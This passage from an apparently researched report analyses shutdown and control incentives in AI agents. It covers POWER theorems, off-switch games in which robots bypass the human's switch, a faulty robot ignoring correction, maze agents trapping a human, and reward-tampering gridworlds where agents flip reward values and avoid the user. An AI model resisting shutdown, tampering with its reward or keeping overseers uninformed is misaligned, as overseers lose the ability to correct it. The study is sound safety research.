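The last two rows differ because a million options help only an agent that can choose among them. If chance decides, going down is worth the average of a million rewards, which is very close to 1/2. Going down is then better than going right only when all three rewards on the right are below 1/2, which has probability 1/8.

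Another version of the objection needs no guess about hidden states. Suppose the agent is a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different histories then always lead to different states, so the graph becomes a tree. Suppose also that the student has two actions at every step, and that the blog keeps recording them after the student reaches an end state, where the actions have no other effect. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible blogs, of which 512 begin with "down" and 512 with "right". If each blog has its own independent reward, each first move has a 50% chance of leading to the best blog. All states have the same POWER, and the tendency to go right disappears.

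So the physical situation alone certainly does not determine what is optimal for most goals; the way one describes it matters too. Turner accepts this but denies that anyone is free to choose the description. When engineers train an agent, they decide how to encode its observations and available actions. If the next observation depends only on the present one and the latest action, those encodings and the task's dynamics determine the MDP. Turner considers the suggestion that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost might be "5 googolplex" different final states, and calls it a falsifiable and false claim about the encoding. If it were true, he says, optimal policies really would tend to make Pac-Man die at once.

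This is a good answer for Pac-Man, where anyone can inspect the encoding. For a future system that nobody has built, we can't draw a conclusion from the theorems until somebody specifies what it observes, as Turner partly grants when he says we may be uncertain about the encodings. The blog example also raises a difficulty that remains once the states are fixed. If the encoding did include the blog, most reward functions over those states would treat two blogs that differ in one word as unrelated outcomes, and hardly anybody would give a machine such a goal. If we count only reward functions that ignore the blog, the share that favours going right returns to three quarters. The dispute is then about which goals to count rather than which states exist, and weighting an orbit's members equally, as the theorems do, doesn't settle it.

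Describing the states in more detail can also change what a shutdown theorem implies. One such theorem concerns an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the theorem characterises the agent's unconditional preferences, and that the states should also record whether humans have asked for shutdown. A request is credible evidence that carrying on is dangerous, so many agents that would otherwise prefer to stay on would prefer to be off after receiving one. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tried to interfere with the button. An agent that respects human preferences would care, because in the more detailed description interfering can mean disobeying an order. A defender of the theorem could assume that the agent is confused about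 human preferences or indifferent to them, but that is a much stronger assumption than the original theorem seemed to need.

### A robot that leaves its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an older and more exact form of the idea that a request to shut down carries information. It models a robot and a human who both want what is best for the human, though only the human knows what that is. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot moves first and can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, or announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

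Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A rational human allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. By Theorem 1 in the paper, waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive but could also be negative.

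This example doesn't disprove the theorems about shutdown, because it breaks one of their assumptions. A counting theorem assumes that each agent has a fixed reward function and learns nothing about it from what it observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if an agent in an ordinary MDP is uncertain about its reward but can never learn more, it can behave exactly as if its reward were the average of the possibilities. Their robot can learn more, because the human's decision to press the switch depends on U, and this gives the robot a reason to protect the switch. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

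One such game is enough to refute the claim that every agent with a goal has an incentive to resist shutdown. It is less clear whether the game also refutes Omohundro, who claimed only that the drives appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Building in uncertainty about the goal could count as counteracting them.

The result depends on the human's competence. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the human makes the right decision with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10 × (p − 0.4), which exceeds 2 only if p is above 0.6, the robot's own confidence that the plan is good. With the same payoffs, a robot that was 99% sure would defer only to a human who was right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to obey the toddler.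 Their Corollary 1 states that a robot that is certain of U finds waiting optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related result, that with a boundedly rational human a robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

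Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that also receives a noisy signal of the customer's preferences, and found that it is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the model is limited because the human's press is the only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs and then decide for itself.

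### A sign error in the reward function

Theorem 1 can also be read as a universal claim that a machine unsure what people want will accept correction. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games in which such a machine does not. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The human has a hidden preference θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The human recommends an action, then the robot infers what it can about θ and chooses.

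In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human, but it now values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action, so nothing the human says changes its choice. In the 5% of cases in which the robot is faulty and θ is 1, it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so the expected value is negative.

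Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding obedience does help, because the human can then recommend the safe action first and shutdown afterwards. This yields 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Carey then lets the robot bypass the state in which the command works, and the faulty robot does so. Rewarding the robot as much for shutting down as it expects to get by continuing removes its motive to bypass that state only if the bypass reduces its reward. If the bypass brings even a trivial benefit, the robot takes it and the loss returns.

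The proof that the robot defers assumes that its model of human preferences is correct apart from the one unknown number, and that assumption fails here. A mistake in the reward function or the prior probabilities gives the robot inaccurate beliefs about what the human wants, and no amount of evidence corrects them. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button precisely for the occasions when something else has gone wrong. He suggests a small separate module, simple enough to verify, that would still work if the rest of the system contained errors.

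Even with an accurate model, the robot may not learn enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) disputes this part of their argument, saying that an AI agent might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain to learn our actual preferences. A two-goal lemma in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates the second worry. Suppose one person wants only tea and another is equally happy with tea or coffee, and the robot thinks it equally likely that it is helping either. The person who wants only tea always reaches for tea, and the person who likes both does so half the time. When the robot sees someone reach for tea, its confidence that they want only tea rises from 1/2 to only 2/3, even if the person is perfectly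 rational. This kind of limit appears whenever every action that is best under the true goal is also best under another.

### What the human doesn't know

Carey's robot had a faulty model. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the robot's model is correct, the human is rational and the two share the same payoffs, but the robot still sometimes bypasses the switch. The only change is in what each of them knows. In the paper's File Deletion Game, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files. The human knows the operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

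| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The human then knows the code is modern whenever the assistant waits, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. Under this best pair of policies, the assistant overrides a perfectly rational human whose interests it fully shares in half of all cases.

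The assumption that fails is that the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if she does, it is optimal for the assistant always to wait, and that if the assistant knows everything she knows, it is optimal never to wait. Another of their small examples disproves the natural guess that giving the human more information always makes the assistant wait more.

| Operating system | Code type A | Code type B |
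|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best assistant always waits, and she allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the full version number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and waits only with type B. They then avoid the one combination that yields −5 and run the code in every other case, for an average of 4/3. Always waiting would now average only 7/6, because the human could not infer the type of code from the fact that the assistant had asked.

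Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably help either. If it can report everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to a limited vocabulary takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

The assistant may still wait less when the human knows more, even if she ignores what a request to wait reveals, so the effect doesn't depend on clever coordination. More information can even lower the payoff she shares with the assistant in this case, so an assistant that could choose what she sees might have a reason to keep her less informed.

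## How strong is the tendency once an environment is solved?

The theorems don't show how strong the tendency is, because "most" allows a tie. They can prove that going right is optimal for at least as many permutations of a reward function as the alternative, but the lead could be one permutation or thousands. Turner and colleagues suspect that more complex environments have more pronounced incentives, but they leave open whether the tendency must be stronger when a million different swaps meet the theorem's conditions instead of one. Turner and Tadepalli later partly answered this by guaranteeing a share of at least n/(n + 1) when n suitable copies exist. Since this is only a minimum, finding the actual size requires solving the environment, which can be done by hand for eight states.

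### The eight-state graph with random rewards

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. On the left it can stay at L1 or alternate between L1 and L2. On the right it can stay at R1 or R2, and it can also shut down. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is optimal more often than going left. The shares below were calculated for this report from their graph.

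If the agent could only stay in one place, each of its four choices would be best for a quarter of the goals. Alternating between L1 and L2 changes this slightly. The agent then earns the average of the two rewards, so alternating can be best when L2 has a high reward and L1's reward is only a little lower than that of the best alternative.

Let M be the highest of the rewards at R1, R2 and the terminal state, and suppose L1 falls short of M by an amount a. Alternating beats M if L2 exceeds M by more than a, which has probability 1 − M − a. Adding this up over all possible values of a gives the chance that alternating wins for a given M:

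- M − (3/2)M² if M is at most 1/2
- (1 − M)²/2 if M is above 1/2

M is the largest of three uniform numbers, so its density is 3M². Averaging with that density gives 3/160 from the first case and 4/160 from the second, or 7/160 in total. The left side therefore wins for 1/4 + 7/160 of the goals. R1, R2 and the terminal state are interchangeable, so each of them loses a third of the 7/160. The results are:

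- right: 113/240, or 47.1%
- left: 47/160, or 29.4%
- shutdown: 113/480, or 23.5%

Moving right is optimal for 1.6 times as many goals as moving left, and exactly twice as many as shutting down. The gap depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0 it considers only the reward of the next state, and each of the three moves is best for a third of the goals.

The strength of the tendency also depends on the rewards. If one random state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, left and right tie for a far-sighted agent, as they did with discounting. The same graph can therefore give a gap of 1.6 to 1 or no gap.

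Eight different rewards can also produce the tie, so it doesn't depend on having many zeros. For example, the states could have the rewards 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, in random order. If L2 has the highest reward of the five states where the agent can spend its time, alternating earns half of that reward, which is still more than the agent can get elsewhere. Left therefore wins whenever L1 or L2 has the highest reward of the five, and right wins whenever R1 or R2 does.

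If the same numbers are made negative, alternating is never worthwhile when L2 has the best reward and L1 one of the worst, so each of the four places to stay is optimal a quarter of the time.

| Rewards, in random order | Left | Right | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 9, 27, … | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Independent and uniform | 29.4% | 47.1% | 23.5% |
| −1, −3, −9, −27, … | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The first and last rows are the limits. If the eight rewards all differ, and leaving aside exact ties, left gets at least a quarter of the orbit, because L1 is the best of the four places to stay in a quarter of the orbit. Left gets at most two fifths, because it can be optimal only when L1 or L2 has the highest of the five rewards. Shutdown therefore always gets between 20% and 25%, and right gets between one and two times as much as left. Right and left get equal shares for goals with one outcome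 far better than the rest, and right gets twice as much for goals with a few terrible outcomes.

Strength can also be measured by the difference in reward, which gives a smaller gap. For uniform rewards, right is better for 60% more goals than left is, but a far-sighted agent that has gone right averages only about 14% more reward per step than one that has gone left (2/3 against 7/12).

### Estimating POWER by sampling

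Exact calculation becomes impractical very quickly as the number of states grows. The usual alternative is to sample goals:

1. Draw a random reward for every state.
2. Find the optimal value V* of every state by value iteration, the repeated Bellman calculation that solved the five-by-five grid.
3. For each state, subtract its own reward from V* and rescale, as in the definition of POWER.
4. Repeat with many reward functions and average the results for each state.

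Suppose one draw in the eight-state graph gives rewards of 0.2 to L1, 0.9 to L2, 0.5 to R1, 0.4 to R2 and 0.7 to the terminal state. At γ = 0.9, step 3 gives 0.7 for the terminal state, 0.57 for L1 and 0.5 for R1. This is the reverse of the states' true order of POWER, which is why step 4 needs many draws. The estimate for the terminal state is typically off by about 0.03 with 100 draws and about 0.003 with 10,000.

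The same draws can be used to estimate the share of goals that favour each move, by counting how often each move is best.

Value iteration adds a second error, which shrinks by a factor of γ with each pass over the states. Reducing it a thousandfold takes three passes at γ = 0.1 and almost 700 at γ = 0.99. Value iteration therefore takes the most computation for far-sighted agents, which the shutdown theorem is about.

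### One agent in a maze

The most extensive published use of this method is *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a three-part series from October 2022 by the AI safety company Gladstone AI. The series examines whether AIs that learn faster than humans would, by default, compete with them. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) is the last part. Edouard Harris co-founded Gladstone, and simonsdsuo is Simon Suo's forum name.

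The series begins with one agent on a grid. The agent can move to a neighbouring open cell or stay put, and rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. On a seven-by-seven maze with 31 open cells, the pattern depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it is about the same at every junction.

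As γ rises, high POWER values gather in a few cells near the middle. The series compares two junctions with the same number of exits. The bottom right of the maze is at least ten steps from the first junction, while every cell is within seven steps of the second. A short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. The same shift appears on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

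Some of these results can be worked out by hand. When γ is close to 0, POWER is the average of the best reward among the cells the agent can be in next, so it depends only on the number of exits. It is 2/3 at a dead end, where the agent has two possible next cells, 3/4 in a corridor, where it has three, and 4/5 at a junction with three exits, where it has four.

The theory also predicts that neighbouring cells differ little in POWER when the agent is far-sighted, which qualifies the finding that POWER "concentrates". Turner and colleagues show that when moves are reversible and rewards lie between 0 and 1, neighbouring cells can differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 that limit is 0.01, so a far-sighted agent in this maze loses little by being in a low-POWER cell. At γ = 0.01, a dead end and a three-way junction differ by about 0.13. This change in scale isn't visible in the heat maps,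 because the animated version rescales the colours for each discount rate. The claims in the series are, however, explicitly about relative POWER.

In the series' grids, absolute POWER always increases with foresight, because an agent that can stay in any cell has no reason to move on unless it expects something better. The series also claims that this is true in general, but the POWER of L1 in the eight-state graph falls as γ rises.

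Between the two extremes, the computation does add information. Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues doesn't imply that the centre of the three-by-three grid ranks above a corner. To apply it, we would need to swap cells so that every worthwhile route from the corner became a route from the centre. Such a swap would have to map the grid onto itself, and no symmetry of a square moves a corner to the middle. The ranking is intuitive, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it, so we had to solve the grid to confirm it.

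### Two agents with unrelated goals

The second and third parts of the series put two agents on the same grid. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. The original definition of POWER doesn't carry over directly, because the best policy for each agent depends on what the other does, and there may be several equilibria. The series gets around this by solving for the agents one at a time:

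1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Find H's optimal policy while A moves at random. This represents a person who has learned to live in a world without AI.
3. Freeze H's policy, and find A's optimal policy against it. This represents an AI that learns so fast that the person seems to stand still.
4. Let the two policies run together, work out what each agent collects from every starting position, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

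This gives each agent a POWER value at each joint state (pair of positions). H's POWER is no longer an average of optimal values, because H keeps following a policy that is no longer optimal once A arrives. The theorems about optimal policies therefore do not apply to H's POWER.

The main statistic is the correlation between the two agents' POWERs across all joint states. A positive correlation means the agents tend to find the same situations useful, while a negative one means situations that help one agent tend to hurt the other.

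The three-by-three grid has 81 joint states. When both agents always have the same reward function, the correlation is exactly 1. According to the series, this follows mathematically from the set-up, since both agents receive the same reward at the same moment. H has slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). With identical goals, H benefits more from A's freedom of movement than from its own, because A has adapted to the situation and H hasn't.

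When the two reward functions are independent, the correlation is about −0.5. H does best when it is in the centre and A is in a corner. The series calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the positions useful to each agent conflict even though their goals are unrelated. This happens although, in this version, the agents can share a cell and walk through each other.

The series then mixes the two cases by giving the agents the same reward function with some probability and independent ones otherwise. The POWERs stop being negatively correlated once the rewards have a correlation of about 0.2. The series presents this as a sign that avoiding conflict takes non-trivial alignment effort. But under this kind of mixing, each POWER is a weighted average of its values in the two pure cases, so the 0.2 threshold follows from the two maps already computed. The series notes that a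 different way of mixing could give a different threshold.

Surprisingly, the agents compete even though they can't touch each other, because of how the experiment defines a goal. Harris and simonsdsuo explain in a footnote that every joint state has its own independent reward, so H's reward for a cell depends on where A is. H may like the top left cell when A is in the centre and dislike it when A is one step to the right. Each time A moves, H faces a new set of rewards.

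A two-by-two example, simpler than anything in the series, shows the effect. A person chooses a row and an AI chooses a column. Each of the four cells has two independent uniform rewards, one for the person and one for the AI. The person expects the AI to choose at random, so she picks the row with the higher average reward for her. The AI knows her choice and picks the column it prefers in that row.

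| Columns open to the AI | Person's average reward | AI's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Two | 37/60, or about 0.62 | 2/3 |

Opening a second column helps the AI and hurts the person, although their goals are unrelated. She does worse because she doesn't know which column will come up, not because the AI is working against her. She would do exactly as badly if it tossed a coin.

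If each agent cared only about its own position, the effect would disappear. The person would average 2/3 whether the AI had one column or two. On the grid, too, H's POWER would not depend on where A was, and the correlation between the POWERs would be 0. So the results without physical contact depend entirely on assuming that each agent cares, in an arbitrary way, about where the other one is. Some real goals are like this, and many are only partly so. The series doesn't report the correlation for goals in between.

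### Agents that get in each other's way

In the third part, Harris and simonsdsuo return to the maze, which has 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and keep the two agents' rewards independent. They then add a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 joint states. The correlations between the agents' POWERs are:

| Discount rate | Agents can overlap | Agents can't overlap |
|---|---|---|
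| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative. The new rule makes the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents and more negative for far-sighted ones.

For the short-sighted agents, Harris and simonsdsuo trace the change by comparing two joint states. H stands in the same cell in both, but A is next to H in a corridor in the first and further off at a junction in the second. Without the rule, H has a POWER of 0.680 in the first state and 0.653 in the second, because A has fewer places to go from the corridor. With the rule, A blocks one of H's exits in the first state, and H's POWER is 0.640 in the first and 0.651 in the second. Being adjacent restricts both agents, so both have less POWER there, and this shared loss makes the correlation less negative. Harris and simonsdsuo describe the agents as collaborating to avoid each other, which seems generous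 because H fixed its policy while A was still moving at random.

The correlation of −0.54 means that the two agents' POWERs fairly consistently move in opposite directions, but it doesn't measure the size of those changes. It would be the same if every difference were a hundred times smaller. Moving A from the corridor to the junction lowers H's POWER by 0.027, or about 4%.

In the far-sighted case, A's POWER is highest when H is in one of two cells of the dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze and A is close enough to reach the exit and trap H there. H's POWER in those cells is much lower than elsewhere. Nobody programmed this strategy. While trying different discount rates, Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of it appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they don't publish the data for that.

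The maps show the value of being able to trap H, which is different from trapping it. To block the corridor, A has to stand at its mouth, which limits A's own movement. A has more POWER a couple of steps away, where it can still choose to block the corridor. Whether it does depends on its reward function.

The result also depends on how the experiment defines goals. A's rewards depend on where H is, so trapping H gives A more control over which rewards it collects. If A's rewards depended only on its own position, it would gain nothing from trapping H, unless H might otherwise get in its way.

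### "Direct experimental evidence"

According to the summary of *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, the results are "direct experimental evidence" for the instrumental convergence thesis. That claim is more accurate for some results and some parts of the thesis than for others.

The series bears on Thorstad's claim about which means serve many goals, but not on Thorstad's other claim, about what agents will in fact do. Although the series describes agents as "learning" and "training", it computes the policies H and A by value iteration, with the rules of the maze fully known. The experiments therefore don't show whether an agent that had to learn from limited experience would end up with similar policies.

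For the claim about goals, several findings were inevitable: the map of exits for short-sighted agents, the small differences for far-sighted ones, and the perfect correlation for identical goals. The ranking of cells at intermediate discount rates could have come out differently, although most people would have expected the centre to rank highest.

The theorems settle less about the two-agent results, because they assume a single agent and don't address whether seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. A computed case in which it does is therefore new information. The sign of the no-overlap rule's effect depends on foresight and would have been hard to guess. These cases show that agents with unrelated goals can have a reason to get in each other's way.

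Harris and simonsdsuo's experiments don't establish how common such conflict is. They call their results existence proofs, say that their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples", and report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. In their early tests, the policy A was given while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly. H was usually less robust to A's later optimisation if that initial policy was deterministic instead of random.

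The public presentation was bolder. Towards Data Science's *New Research*, a podcast episode about Harris's work hosted by another co-founder of Gladstone, has the headline "Advanced AI may tend to seek power *by default*". Two agents in a 31-cell maze are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

Neither agent in the maze experiments can be shut down, so the series doesn't measure the tendency to avoid shutdown, which holds for roughly three goals in four in the eight-state graph. Shutdown would be easy to add. A reader of the series objected that, if power means having options, a baby has more power than an adult, because every decision in a finite life closes off some possibilities. One could test this by adding a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of steps and can never leave. POWER should then fall as the end approaches. Letting the agent postpone death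 would bring the experiment closer to the question about shutdown.

Gladstone has released POWERplay, a Python package for such experiments. LessWrong's topic page *Power Seeking (AI)* dates the release to 24 October 2022. The package estimates POWER for one agent or for the two-agent set-up, on environments and starting policies that the user defines. It includes functions that reproduce the figures in the series, along with about 500 megabytes of finished runs for comparison. Its developers hoped that a graduate student who knew some Python could reproduce the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

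The most useful new run might use different reward distributions, as Harris and simonsdsuo suggest. They point out that real rewards are sparser than uniform ones and often follow power laws, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. In the eight-state graph, such rewards eliminate right's lead over left but barely change the share of goals that favour shutdown. Nobody has shown whether the negative correlations in the maze are as sensitive to the reward distribution.

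Few people seem to have taken up the offer. The later posts listed on LessWrong, from early 2023, are theoretical, including one that restates the theorem in category theory. There doesn't appear to be a published independent replication from 2025 or 2026 either, so the correlations still come from one team's runs of its own code.

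## What do gridworlds add to theorems about tampering and control?

The agents in the maze had random goals, whereas incentive theorems assume one fixed objective. Several of these theorems concern an agent's influence over a person's opinions or over its own reward. The small environments that accompany these theorems range from a grid analyzed on paper to a simulated 3D world in which neural networks trained for hours.

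### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the quantities it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into a chance or utility node means one quantity affects another. An arrow into a decision node means the agent can observe that quantity when it chooses.

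*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. The system observes a model of the reader's original opinions and then chooses a post. The reader's later opinions depend on the original opinions and the post, and the clicks depend on the post and the later opinions.

Here are some invented click rates for this diagram:

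| Post | Mild reader | Angry reader |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40% | 20% |
| Inflammatory | 30% | 60% |

Suppose an inflammatory post makes any reader angry before they decide whether to click, while a calm post leaves their mood unchanged. The best post to show a mild reader is then the inflammatory one, with a click rate of 60%.

An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exists if the agent's choice affects its expected utility by way of that variable. To test for one, keep the post that the optimal policy chose, but give the reader the opinions they would have had after a different post. In the example, a mild reader who saw the inflammatory post without becoming angry would click 30% of the time instead of 60%. Half the clicks come from the change in opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over them. (The formal definition requires a difference under every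 optimal policy.)

A system has a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, make a different choice for a different value of that variable. With these click rates, the system has no response incentive on the reader's original opinions, because the inflammatory post is best for both mild and angry readers.

Everitt and colleagues prove that anyone can check for both incentives from the diagram alone. By their Theorem 18, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. By Theorem 12, it admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if a path still runs from the variable to the decision after we delete every observation that carries no useful information about the utility.

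Here, "admits" means only that at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive. If the path is missing, no numbers can produce it. The recommender's diagram has a path from the original opinions through the model to the post, so it admits a response incentive, but the click rates above do not produce one.

The deletion step matters in another of their examples, where a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In this imagined cohort, race affects which school a student attended, the school affects the grades, and gender affects neither. The theorem deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction and leaves the path from race through the school. The predictor can therefore have an incentive to respond to race, which it doesn't observe, but not to gender, which it observes.

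A control incentive also requires that the decision can affect the variable. The recommender would benefit from being able to choose the reader's original opinions, but no arrow leads from the post back to them. Carey (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explains that an earlier definition left out this requirement and so overstated agents' incentives by including events they could not feasibly bring about.

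Everitt and colleagues suggest a redesign that removes the recommender's control incentive, its incentive to change readers' opinions. Its reward becomes the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the reader's original preferences, which removes the arrow from later opinions to the reward. With the click rates above, the system now shows mild readers the calm post (40% against 30%) and angry readers the inflammatory one (60% against 20%), so it has gained a response incentive.

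The redesigned system can still change opinions as a side effect. If mild readers clicked on inflammatory posts 45% of the time even without getting angry, the system would show them those posts and make them angry, although it would gain nothing from the anger. The redesign also fails if the model learns from readers whose opinions earlier posts have already changed.

A concrete environment can supply two things that the diagrams don't. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria use no numbers and so can't compare the strength of different incentives. A path in a diagram also shows only that some environment has the incentive, and that environment might be very contrived.

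### A reward that the agent can edit

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of diagram to agents that interfere with their own reward. Its running example is a gridworld in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The intended task is to bring only diamonds to a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

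The reward the agent actually receives depends on two numbers stored on tiles in the grid, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each number is +1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. At the start the numbers are set wrongly, so the agent is rewarded for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the numbers.

An ordinary MDP can't represent tampering with feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that its reward both defines the task by which we judge the agent and gives the agent the feedback from which it learns, so the feedback can't be wrong. The rocks-and-diamonds grid separates these two roles, but the separation depends on the designer labelling one reward as "intended". Without that label, the two tiles would be part of a puzzle, and flipping them would be a clever way to score.

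The diagram for this grid contains two kinds of path from the agent's first action to its reward. The agent can raise the reward through the state of the grid, by pushing a diamond into the goal area, or through the stored numbers, by flipping one of them. The second kind of path creates the incentive to tamper. According to Everitt and colleagues, an optimal agent that maximises the observed reward sets both numbers to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

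They then go through several other objectives:

| Objective | Optimal behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximise the observed reward | Sets both numbers to +1, gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Judge the future by the present numbers, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and the number tiles, gathers rocks |
| Judge the future by the present numbers, ignoring later changes | Neither avoids the user nor flips the numbers, gathers diamonds |
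| Learn what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, gathers diamonds |
| Use the numbers that a fixed safe policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction, gathers diamonds |

The second and third objectives both score future states with the numbers the agent has now, which removes the direct path from later numbers to the reward. They differ in whether the agent allows for the fact that it will choose its next action according to whatever the numbers are by then. An agent that allows for this has an indirect path from its first action to the reward, through the next numbers, its next action, and a state that the first numbers will score. It therefore protects its present numbers, including the wrong ones, by keeping away from the user. Omohundro made the same argument about goal preservation in words. An agent that plans as if its present numbers would govern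 all its later actions has no such path, so it has no reason to resist correction.

The agent has no reason to seek correction either. It ends up gathering diamonds because Everitt and colleagues placed the user along its natural route. If the user stood in a far corner, an agent with the same objective would have no motive to go there and would carry on collecting rocks. The claim they derive from the diagram would still hold in that layout, since it covers only the absence of an incentive to influence the numbers.

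The last two objectives deal with this by making the reward depend on something the agent can't alter. An agent that learns what the user intends treats the user's corrections as evidence, and its only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues note that this could include interrogating the user by force. The designer must also specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's goals, and a mistake there can lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction. Even with a correct model, the evidence may not be enough to determine those goals, as in the 2026 tea-drinker example.

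The counterfactual objective doesn't require the designer to specify that relationship. The designer picks a safe policy, which in this grid means walking to the user and staying there, and the agent works out what its reward function would have become under that policy. The agent may then ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

The claims about the two objectives that use the present numbers rest on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues represent as missing arrows in their diagrams. Both claims require that the stored numbers affect only the reward and the agent's choices, and that the reward function evaluates states of the world, not later versions of itself. If the agent takes later changes to the numbers into account, the numbers must also carry no information about how the world will develop. The grid satisfies all of these assumptions by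 construction, because rocks and diamonds move the same way whatever the numbers are. Outside the grid, the first assumption can fail. For example, an agent might edit its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate.

The paper includes pseudo-code for seven agents and a link to an implementation of the environment, but nobody ran an agent for the paper. The behaviours in the table were therefore worked out by hand, and it is still untested whether a learning agent would find the number tiles. The paper describes empirical checks as an important next step.

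From the diagram alone, Everitt and colleagues can claim only that a standard agent *may* have an incentive to tamper. The grid adds an uncontrived case in which it does, and also shows that a partial fix can produce an agent that avoids correction.

The criterion in *Agent Incentives* covers only one decision, but the grid involves many. Choosing a whole policy at the start can count as one decision, but an agent whose objective changes with the stored numbers behaves like several agents in turn. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes existing incentive results as limited to one agent and one decision, and proposes causal games as a basis for extending them. The reward-tampering paper relies mostly on the easy half of the criterion, that an agent can't gain by influencing something that doesn't affect its reward.

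### Faking the evidence

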